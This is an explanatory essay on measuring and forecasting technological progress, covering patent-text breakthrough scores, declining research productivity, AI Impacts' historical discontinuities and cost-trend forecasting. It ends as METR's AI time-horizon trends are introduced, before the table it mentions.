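Citations are also a poor guide to nineteenth-century patents, because US patents did not routinely list them until 1947. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy avoided this problem in *Measuring technological innovation over the long run* (2021) by comparing the wording of US patents since 1840. They looked for patents that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones.

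They turned each patent into a list of terms and gave more weight to rare terms, measuring rarity only against patents filed up to that time. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became so common that a count over all years would have given it almost no weight.

Kelly and colleagues then took each patent's total similarity to the patents of the following ten years and divided it by its total similarity to those of the previous five. If the totals are 60 and 20, the score is 3. A patent that copies its predecessors may also resemble later patents, but its score will be lower because the second total is large too. After adjusting for differences between years, they called the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs.

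Breakthroughs per person came in three main waves. Electricity and transport dominated in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The third wave overlaps with the decades when the disruption index for patents was falling. It also seems to conflict with the decline that Bowen and colleagues found in patent texts, but they averaged over patents, while Kelly and colleagues counted the top ones. As with papers, the average can fall while the number of breakthroughs holds steady or rises.

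Adjusting scores between years corrects for changes in vocabulary and the quality of scanned documents, but it also removes any change in the average importance of patents. The waves therefore reflect only the number of patents and the spread of their scores. The United States granted about 62,000 patents for inventions in 1980 and 157,000 in 2000. If a tenth of each year's patents were breakthroughs, their number would have risen from 6,200 to 15,700 even if patents had become no more important. Some of the latest wave may therefore reflect a greater willingness to patent.

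The ten-year forward window also makes forecasting harder. In 2026 it is complete only for patents from 2016 or earlier, so a wave that began with recent AI systems would be mostly invisible. A shorter window would include newer patents but favour technologies that others can imitate quickly, such as software, over slower ones, such as a new material that takes factories fifteen years to adopt.

### AI papers and patents

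Studies of AI itself give conflicting results. Tang and colleagues, whose study is listed in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, find that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014. Cao and Cai examined US AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and find a noticeable decline in disruptiveness over the last two decades in nearly all branches of the field.

Both could be right, since papers and patents have different purposes. Some of a patent's citations are added by examiners, who search for earlier inventions whether or not the inventor relied on them. Research on neural networks attracted many newcomers after 2014. If they cited the recent papers that introduced them to the subject but not the older literature, Ni would rise for those recent papers. There might be a similar effect if computer scientists narrowed their attention to a few methods. Meanwhile, companies may have been patenting refinements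 and applications of the same methods, which would count as consolidation.

The movement of researchers between universities and companies could also contribute. Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved into industry later produced less disruptive work. This is weak evidence of how capable their systems became. A company may greatly improve performance by training an existing type of model on far more data, but a paper describing the result would probably score as consolidating, because later authors would cite it together with the paper that introduced the design.

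Another study in the inventory finds that economics papers involving machine learning became more disruptive after 2010. This is evidence about progress made using AI, whereas the studies by Tang and by Cao and Cai concern progress in AI itself. It is also weak evidence, because economists who adopt a new method will cite different sources from colleagues who do not.

The AI papers and patents in these studies predate the rapid improvement of language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A paper published in 2023 will not have a complete five-year score until 2028.

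## Research productivity and economic growth

Citation scores depend on how researchers and patent examiners refer to earlier work, which changes over time. Economists can avoid this problem by measuring how much research it took to improve results such as bushels of corn per acre or transistors per chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. They found that in nearly every case, the same amount of research produced much slower growth than it used to.

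### Growth divided by effort

Their measure is a simple ratio:

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. If an industry spends $10 million on research when those earnings average $100,000, it has 100 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Many models of economic growth assume that the ratio of the growth rate to the effective number of researchers stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep an economy growing at 2% a year forever.

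The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is continuous growth of about 35% a year, a rate Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, fell by a factor of 18. This is a decline of 6.8% a year, or a halving every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to keep chips improving at the same rate.

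The estimate of an 18-fold fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors, the fall was 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company.

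| Outcome | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21, or no halving |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
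| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting the relevant research, and by one of them, cotton research became more productive. For diseases, the slower decline comes from measuring effort by publications, and the faster one from measuring it by clinical trials. The choice makes a large difference for cancer.

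The starting date matters for cancer too. Research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Then, between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight to just over one, a decline of roughly 10% a year. Measured from 1975, the decline is 5.7% a year.

To measure research productivity across the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured inputs of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and the growth rate of TFP fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, almost entirely because effort rose.

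### Equal steps or equal percentages

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Suppose ten researchers work on a crop whose yield rises by two bushels per acre every year.

| Year | Yield (bushels per acre) | Gain per researcher (bushels) | Percentage growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.20% |
| 25 | 150 | 0.2 | 0.13% |
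| 50 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.10% |

These researchers have become half as productive by the percentage definition, but their productivity hasn't changed by the absolute definition. The two definitions can even give opposite results. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show this in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) with an invented wheat yield that starts at 100 bushels. Its growth slows gradually from 3% to 2% a year over forty years, while the number of researchers stays fixed. Percentage growth per researcher falls by a third, but the yearly gain rises from 3 bushels to 5.4, so each researcher becomes 80% more productive in absolute terms.

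The choice matters far more for chips. The number of transistors added per year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change definitions between cases. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose roughly in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measure crops by percentage growth and medicine by years of life. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, measured research productivity will fall whenever effort rises, however fast the field advanced.

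Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit, so they focus on percentage growth, the kind that raised living standards in countries such as the United States for more than a century. They added that if even linear progress requires exponentially growing research, then exponential progress is certainly getting harder. They had already conceded in the paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

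The reply is convincing on that narrower question, but it doesn't show that individual ideas have become harder to find. Showing that would require an independent way to decide what counts as one idea.

Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) further supports the absolute definition. He finds that TFP grows by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth gradually falls towards zero. According to NYU Stern, his evidence includes British data for 1600–1914 and American data from 1890 onwards. The yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon report that a statistical comparison on US data favours the additive model even when the exponential model is given a large initial advantage.

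A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays the critique that linear growth fits recent data better mainly because of how Philippon modelled random errors, and that exponential growth fits longer periods better. The breaks also limit the linear model's usefulness for forecasting. Over four centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve, and the model does not predict when the next break will come.

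The two models barely differ over a short forecast. With TFP starting at 100 and initially growing by 1.5% a year, it will reach 115 in ten years if it grows by the same amount each year, and 116 if it grows by the same percentage. After fifty years, the figures are 175 and 211.

The direction of the trend for chips depends on which definition is used, but research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell sharply under both. Even if TFP rose by the same amount each year while effort grew 23-fold, each unit of effort added about one twenty-third as much as before.

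### Whether TFP measures ideas

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a poor measure of invention over short periods. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over those years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew by 16% and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Recessions, management and badly allocated capital all affect TFP, and free services such as Wikipedia add little to measured output, however useful they are.

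These examples make it unwise to infer from a decade of slow TFP growth that there were few discoveries. They affect the long-run result less, because most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. Effort rose 23-fold, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would have had to rise from 1.5% to about 35% a year. If true growth in the 2000s was twice the measured rate, the halving time for research productivity would lengthen only from about 13 years to about 17.

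Effort is hard to measure too. Bloom and colleagues assume that wages reflect talent, so hiring weaker researchers adds less to their count of effective researchers. Guzey and colleagues doubt this, citing Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, who earned $25,000 as an engineer in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average college-educated man. They also show that four adjustments would turn the 18-fold rise in chip research into a fall of half. The first, leaving out research on other products, comes from the original paper. The other three are guesses about how far researchers spread across new uses of semiconductors, how much talent moved to software and how bureaucratic the firms became. Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the true number stayed constant, so the exercise is stronger evidence that the estimate is imprecise than that its direction is wrong.

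### Harder to find or harder to use

Research spending can fail to raise growth because researchers produce fewer ideas for the money, or because the economy gains less from other sources of growth while ideas keep coming. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input increased. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

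A rise in patents per research dollar could mean only that firms became more willing to patent. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, released in 2025, partly addresses this concern by finding little evidence of a decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. Even so, a patent is a legal claim, and the average one may have contained less new knowledge in 2015 than in 1980. Older studies that Bloom and colleagues cite found that patents per research dollar were falling, so the result may also depend on the period studied.

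The distinction matters for forecasts that treat AI as a large number of extra researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause, more researchers would make up for lower gains per researcher, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains. If Fort and colleagues are right, the extra researchers might produce plenty of ideas while growth stayed slow for other reasons. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In that case, a forecast of rapid discovery and a forecast of slow economic growth could both be correct.

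### Total progress and progress per researcher

In a 2019 survey, the economists Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood concluded that scientific progress had slowed, based on a wide range of measures including TFP, crop yields and Moore's law. Some of these measure total progress, while others measure progress per person or per researcher, and the size of the slowdown depends on which one a forecaster uses. In data from Bloom and colleagues, US growth fell by less than half while growth per researcher fell 41-fold. According to Philippon, the total yearly gain in TFP has not fallen since about 1930.

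Huebner divided by population, which gives yet another measure, the number of ideas per person. Living standards depend more on the total number of ideas, because a billion people can use the same vaccine design or sorting algorithm at once.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post on the same debate, argues that total growth depends on the balance between the rising difficulty of finding ideas and the rising capacity to look for them. It infers that capacity has usually outpaced difficulty, because growth accelerated over most of history.

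### Why economic data date breakthroughs late

Breakthroughs also show up in economic statistics long after they happen. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares the early decades of electric power with a puzzle economists faced at the time, which was why microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology had brought disappointing gains in measured productivity.

The light bulb dates from 1879, and by 1881 both New York and London had generating stations. But around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factory design was one reason. A steam-powered factory had several floors stacked around one huge engine, which ran a whole production line through belts that all moved at the same speed, according to the History News Network. Replacing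 the engine with an electric motor changed little. To gain much more, owners had to give machines their own motors and rearrange the building around the flow of work.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity to after the First World War, about forty years after the light bulb. New factories then saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. The lag for computers was shorter, at about 25 years, measured from 1971, when the transistor counts behind Moore's law begin, to the strong US productivity growth of 1996 to 2004. Two technologies are too few to establish a typical delay, but the lag for computers is within the 20 to 30 years that Silverberg reported from his work with Lehnert, and the lag after the light bulb is longer.

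A forecaster who dated breakthroughs by productivity growth would therefore place electricity in the 1920s and computers in the 1990s. Bloom and colleagues also divide each decade's growth by the research effort of the same decade, although, because of the delay, earlier researchers may have produced much of that growth. While effort grows steadily and the lag stays constant, this hardly affects the halving time, because every decade's figure is off by the same proportion. But if research effort suddenly rose tenfold and growth did not respond for twenty years, measured research productivity would immediately fall by 90% and stay there for those twenty years, even if the new research was excellent.

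### When research effort jumps

In the growth model that Bloom and colleagues consider broadly consistent with their evidence, progress itself lowers research productivity. Researchers use up the easier improvements, so the next ones take more work, and a larger workforce uses up the easier ones sooner. If productivity instead halved every 13 years regardless of progress, a tenfold jump in effort would make growth permanently ten times faster than it would otherwise have been.

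Each 1% improvement in chip density lowered research productivity by only about 0.2%, compared with 3.4% for each 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Each improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder, but research productivity still fell quickly because so many people were making so much progress.

Suppose research effort has long doubled every 13 years, so that all past research equals about 19 years of work at today's level. Now suppose AI systems raise effort tenfold overnight, after which it resumes doubling every 13 years. In the next decade, the field does the equivalent of another 132 years of work at today's level, which makes its cumulative research eight times as large. Without the jump, that would have taken three doublings, or 39 years. If progress depends only on the total research done by people and machines, the decade brings 39 years of progress at the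 earlier pace.

| Years since the jump | Total progress, in years at the earlier pace | Current pace, compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.8 times |
| 5 | 26 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 39 | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 56 | 1.4 times |

The calculation works whether progress comes in equal steps or equal percentages, because it measures progress in years of the earlier trend. The field gains a permanent lead of about 43 years, but its pace returns to normal. If effort stayed at the new level, the pace would drop below the old one after about 17 years. The acceleration would last only if effort kept growing faster than before, which could happen if AI also speeds up the research that improves AI.

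Several of the assumptions are generous. Ten times as many researchers may duplicate one another's work, and Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when effort rises suddenly than when it rises over decades. In one of their robustness checks, a tenfold increase in effort would count as only a 5.6-fold increase, which lowers the ten-year figure from 39 years to 33. The calculation also treats AI systems as substitutes for whole researchers, even in running trials or waiting for crops to grow. Where those steps limit the pace of research, effective effort could rise far less than tenfold.

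AI could also make the usual measure of effort misleading. Bloom and colleagues infer effort from spending and wages, so if AI let a laboratory do ten times as much research on the same budget, their method would show no increase in effort. Any faster progress would appear as a rise in research productivity. Economists would need to measure AI's work separately to tell whether ideas had become easier to find or AI was doing more of the research.

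## Performance records of single technologies

Research productivity compares a result with the effort behind it, but forecasters often extend the past trend of the result alone, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft or the price of a solar panel. That works if performance improves smoothly but fails if it leaps. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI will develop, spent several years looking for leaps in the history of technology to help judge whether AI performance might leap too. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) calls such a leap a discontinuity and measures it by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came.

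### How the search worked

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also paid rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples.

They then looked for data on measures that each invention might have changed. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, the measure could be how much cotton a worker cleaned per day or the cost of cleaning it. They preferred measures that had available data and seemed likely to show a jump. They left out measures contrived to show one, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

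At each point in a record, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called the ones that did robust.

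The shape of the assumed trend matters most for big jumps. If the new machine reached 6,000 units instead of 800, the jump would equal 2,695 years of progress on the straight-line trend, but about 687 years on an exponential trend that had been growing by a third of a per cent a year.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on how fast the field was already moving. Doubling a measure that grows by 1% a year takes 70 years of normal progress, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes two years. A 100-year jump in transistor counts would mean multiplying them by about 1.1 quadrillion. Jumps of 100 years will therefore be found mainly in slow-moving fields, and a fast-moving field could change enormously without having one.

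Gaps in the data can also enlarge a jump. Suppose progress speeds up from 1 unit a year to 20 and stays there. The first new data point is a 19-year jump if the data are yearly, but a 95-year jump if they are recorded every five years, although the technology improved in the same way.

### Ten events

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

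| Event | Year | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
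| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

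Some of these jumps followed years of gradual progress that the chosen measure left out. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the transatlantic record. Aircraft became faster every year, and all of that improvement appeared in the record at once in 1919, when their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed. Forecasters who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have anticipated the jump. Grace thinks the same was true of the missile.

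### The *Great Eastern*

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship, in 1858. It measured 22,990 tons by the formula then used for cargo capacity, compared with 3,759 tons for the Royal Navy's largest warship of 1852. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses navy ships as a stand-in for all ships because it lacks a long record of civilian ones. This seems reasonable, since the largest ship in the world in 1855 was only slightly bigger than the largest warships.

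The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by capacity and 407 years ahead by weight. The capacity figure implies that warships had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year. But the record grew by about 0.8% a year between 1804 and 1852, and at that rate the ship was only about 210 years early.

The jump is much smaller still when measured against a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The navy's ships grew in size at an increasing rate, and a hyperbola fits them well. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by capacity and 13 by weight. The capacity curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so it predicts ships of every size by then, and no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years early.

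Neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic curve is a good guide to warship capacity. Measured against the exponential trend, capacity makes eleven moderate jumps, which suggests that the trend fits the data badly. The hyperbola removes all eleven jumps but predicts infinitely large ships within a generation.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere measures the *Great Eastern*'s lead without choosing a curve. He compares the lengths of passenger ships and finds that none exceeded its 211 metres until 1899, 41 years later. This method needs data from after the event, so forecasters at the time could not have used it. The gap also shows how early the ship was commercially. Its owners expected $700,000 from its first American venture but took in $120,000.

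### The transatlantic telegraph

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by steamship, which took about nine days. The first transatlantic cable carried 98 words in roughly 16 hours, or about six words an hour. At that rate, a 140-character message of perhaps 25 words would have taken about four hours, some fifty times faster than by ship. A 98-word message was 13.5 times faster by cable, and Grace points out that the ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

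AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020) measures speed for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length, and finds that the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A newspaper sending a long report would have seen no progress. The cable also failed after about six weeks, and ships were again the fastest option for the next eight years. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. If so, anyone who dates a useful capability by the best performance ever achieved will often date it too early.

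AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The researchers have since acknowledged errors on that page, though they think the conclusion probably stands. The results differ partly because transatlantic messages are a narrow category. Semaphore towers and overland telegraphs sped up messages on land for decades, but a transatlantic record could not show this progress.

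### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best chemical explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT per kilogram. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, counting the bomb's full weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than 3,000 years under the other trends its researchers tried.

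The cost of that power followed a different pattern, and nuclear weapons may at first have been a step backwards. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the latter figure to $111,000. Nuclear weapons later became cheaper than TNT by this measure, with American plans from 2013 implying about $400 a ton.

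These cost figures are weak evidence. The estimate for an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million. The TNT price covers only the explosive, so complete conventional bombs cost more than the comparison suggests. AI Impacts lacks a long series of earlier prices, so it cannot calculate a jump in cost.

In AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, such as explosive power per dollar, because they search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. But power per kilogram jumped, and an air force that could destroy a city with one aircraft instead of several hundred presumably cared a great deal about that too. It is easy to judge a measure the important one only after seeing that it improved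 smoothly.

### Choosing a measure to fit the conclusion

A sceptic could go further and argue that almost any invention looks gradual by some measure over some period, and sudden by another. Almost no invention would then count as a discontinuity if one smooth measure were enough to call progress continuous, while nearly every invention would if one jump were enough to call it discontinuous.

In Sempere's data on the time needed to travel around the world, the size of a jump depends heavily on the scale used. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth was one year ahead of the trend measured in hours, too little to count as a discontinuity under the ten-year rule. If each halving of the time counts as an equal step, the orbit was 27.5 years ahead, a moderate discontinuity. Halvings make more sense here because the trend in hours would eventually predict negative travel times.

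AI Impacts' best answer to this objection is that measures of a technology's features differ systematically from rough measures of its overall performance. Features are desirable but not the technology's main purpose. The size of a ship is a feature, while cotton cleaned per worker per day is a performance measure. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends examined | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
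|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast supports Grace's suggestion, but six performance trends is a small sample. Even if 39% of such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would have about a 5% chance of including none. Several of the feature trends also overlap, because the pyramids count once for each way of measuring tall structures.

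Comparing the number of jumps in different periods is harder still. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found happened after 1800, when records are also much better. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced robust jumps of any size, seven happened by 1960. If each event had been equally likely to happen by 1960 or later, the chance of seven or more happening by 1960 would be about 9%. Many of the records also stop early. The data end in 1929 for message speed, 1976 for aircraft speed and 1993 for superconductors, so later jumps in those trends could not appear.

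Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump. She infers that a jump may signal faster progress to come. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. But the method partly builds in this link, because AI Impacts normally waits until the third point of a faster trend before adopting the new rate, so the first points of any lasting acceleration tend to look like jumps.

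### AlexNet and a two-year record

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, and no other team got below 25%. It is a natural candidate for a jump in AI progress because its success turned the field towards neural networks.

The best error rate fell from 28.2% in the 2010 contest to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points the next year, which would have taken about four years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend by this measure. It puts the lead at four years if each halving of the error counts as an equal step, and six if progress is measured as one divided by the error rate. All three figures are below the ten-year threshold.

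That result is less informative than it seems, because even a perfect program would not have reached the threshold on the plain error rate. Eliminating the 25.8% error rate at 2.4 points a year would take 10.75 years, and subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 9.75 years.

The other measures depend on a single change between two contests, so the researchers describe the shape of the earlier trend as entirely ambiguous. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the earlier rate of progress would have been lower, and AlexNet would have been about 10.1 years ahead on the third measure, making it a moderate discontinuity. A longer record might settle the question, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that a similar contest ran from 2005.

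AlexNet was well ahead of other entries, but with only two earlier contests for comparison, nobody can tell how unusual its lead was. AI Impacts studied one other AI trend, the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. That much longer record contains no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### Smooth trends in cost

While AI Impacts looked for dramatic cases, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well one simple method forecasts costs. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, forecast later costs using only the data up to a given year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for many years and technologies to measure how large the errors usually are.

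Technologies improve at very different rates. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting trend, while nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. But Farmer and Lafond found each technology's own trend to be fairly consistent.

They describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

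y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead. Many earlier studies instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms and treated deviations from it as temporary. In a random walk, a shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises this year's cost by 10%, every later forecast starts 10% higher.

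Shocks therefore accumulate, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the trend. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The second is larger whenever the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. The table shows the typical error for a technology with yearly shocks of about 10%, where 1.5 means that the actual cost is typically 1.5 times higher or lower than the forecast.

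| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 changes | Trend estimated from 20 changes | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 1.56 |

Real errors are probably larger. Farmer and Lafond found that fast years tend to follow fast years, so they extended the model to let shocks reinforce one another. Their records are also short, often only 15 or 20 points, which makes it hard to estimate the usual size of a shock. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses a correction from their work that multiplies the average squared error, relative to the estimated shocks, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The factor is 1.12 for 20 changes and 2 for five. The formula gives no usable answer for three or fewer, and the ImageNet record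 before AlexNet had only one yearly change.

Another popular method, Wright's law, predicts cost from the total number of units produced instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

Some of the 53 technologies changed course abruptly. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks separately, but their measured errors include them, and they concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. For example, they could estimate a roughly 5% probability that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A range of outcomes from a tested method is much more useful than a single extrapolated line, even when the range is wide.

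This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings. Unit cost is among buyers' main concerns, and many small improvements to materials, factories and supply chains affect it, so it should change more smoothly than the height of the tallest building. A forecaster can usually rely on a technology's price trend for a few years, but has much less to go on when predicting the largest example anybody will build.

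### Why the rate of jumps is not a base rate

On average, each trend AI Impacts studied had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, so someone following 100 such trends would expect about one jump a decade. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress, as one would expect if impact is heavy-tailed.

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe the rates of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Grace adds that much of the data is unreliable, though she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three of the ten events. Nobody has measured this rate in a random sample of trends.

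Even if we knew the exact rate of jumps, we would not know the rate of breakthroughs, because the two do not always occur together. Penicillin was a breakthrough, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases doctors treated with it. An earlier drug already worked about as well, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take. The *Great Eastern* was a 400-year jump, but shipbuilders mostly did not follow it for forty years.

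Many breakthroughs also have no performance record that could show a jump. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count reliable records of improvement for just over 30 areas of technology, which together cover less than 15% of US patents. They add that researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements for software or clinical medicine, so forecasters have almost no measurements of past jumps in either field.

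## Trend lines in AI capability and algorithms

AI systems now have several long records of measured performance. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It collects tasks in programming and research, measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and tests which ones a model can complete. From the results it calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the growth rate depends heavily on which years a forecaster uses.

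### Three trends from one record

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times. The longest horizon it lists is 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table projects that horizon forward using each doubling time.

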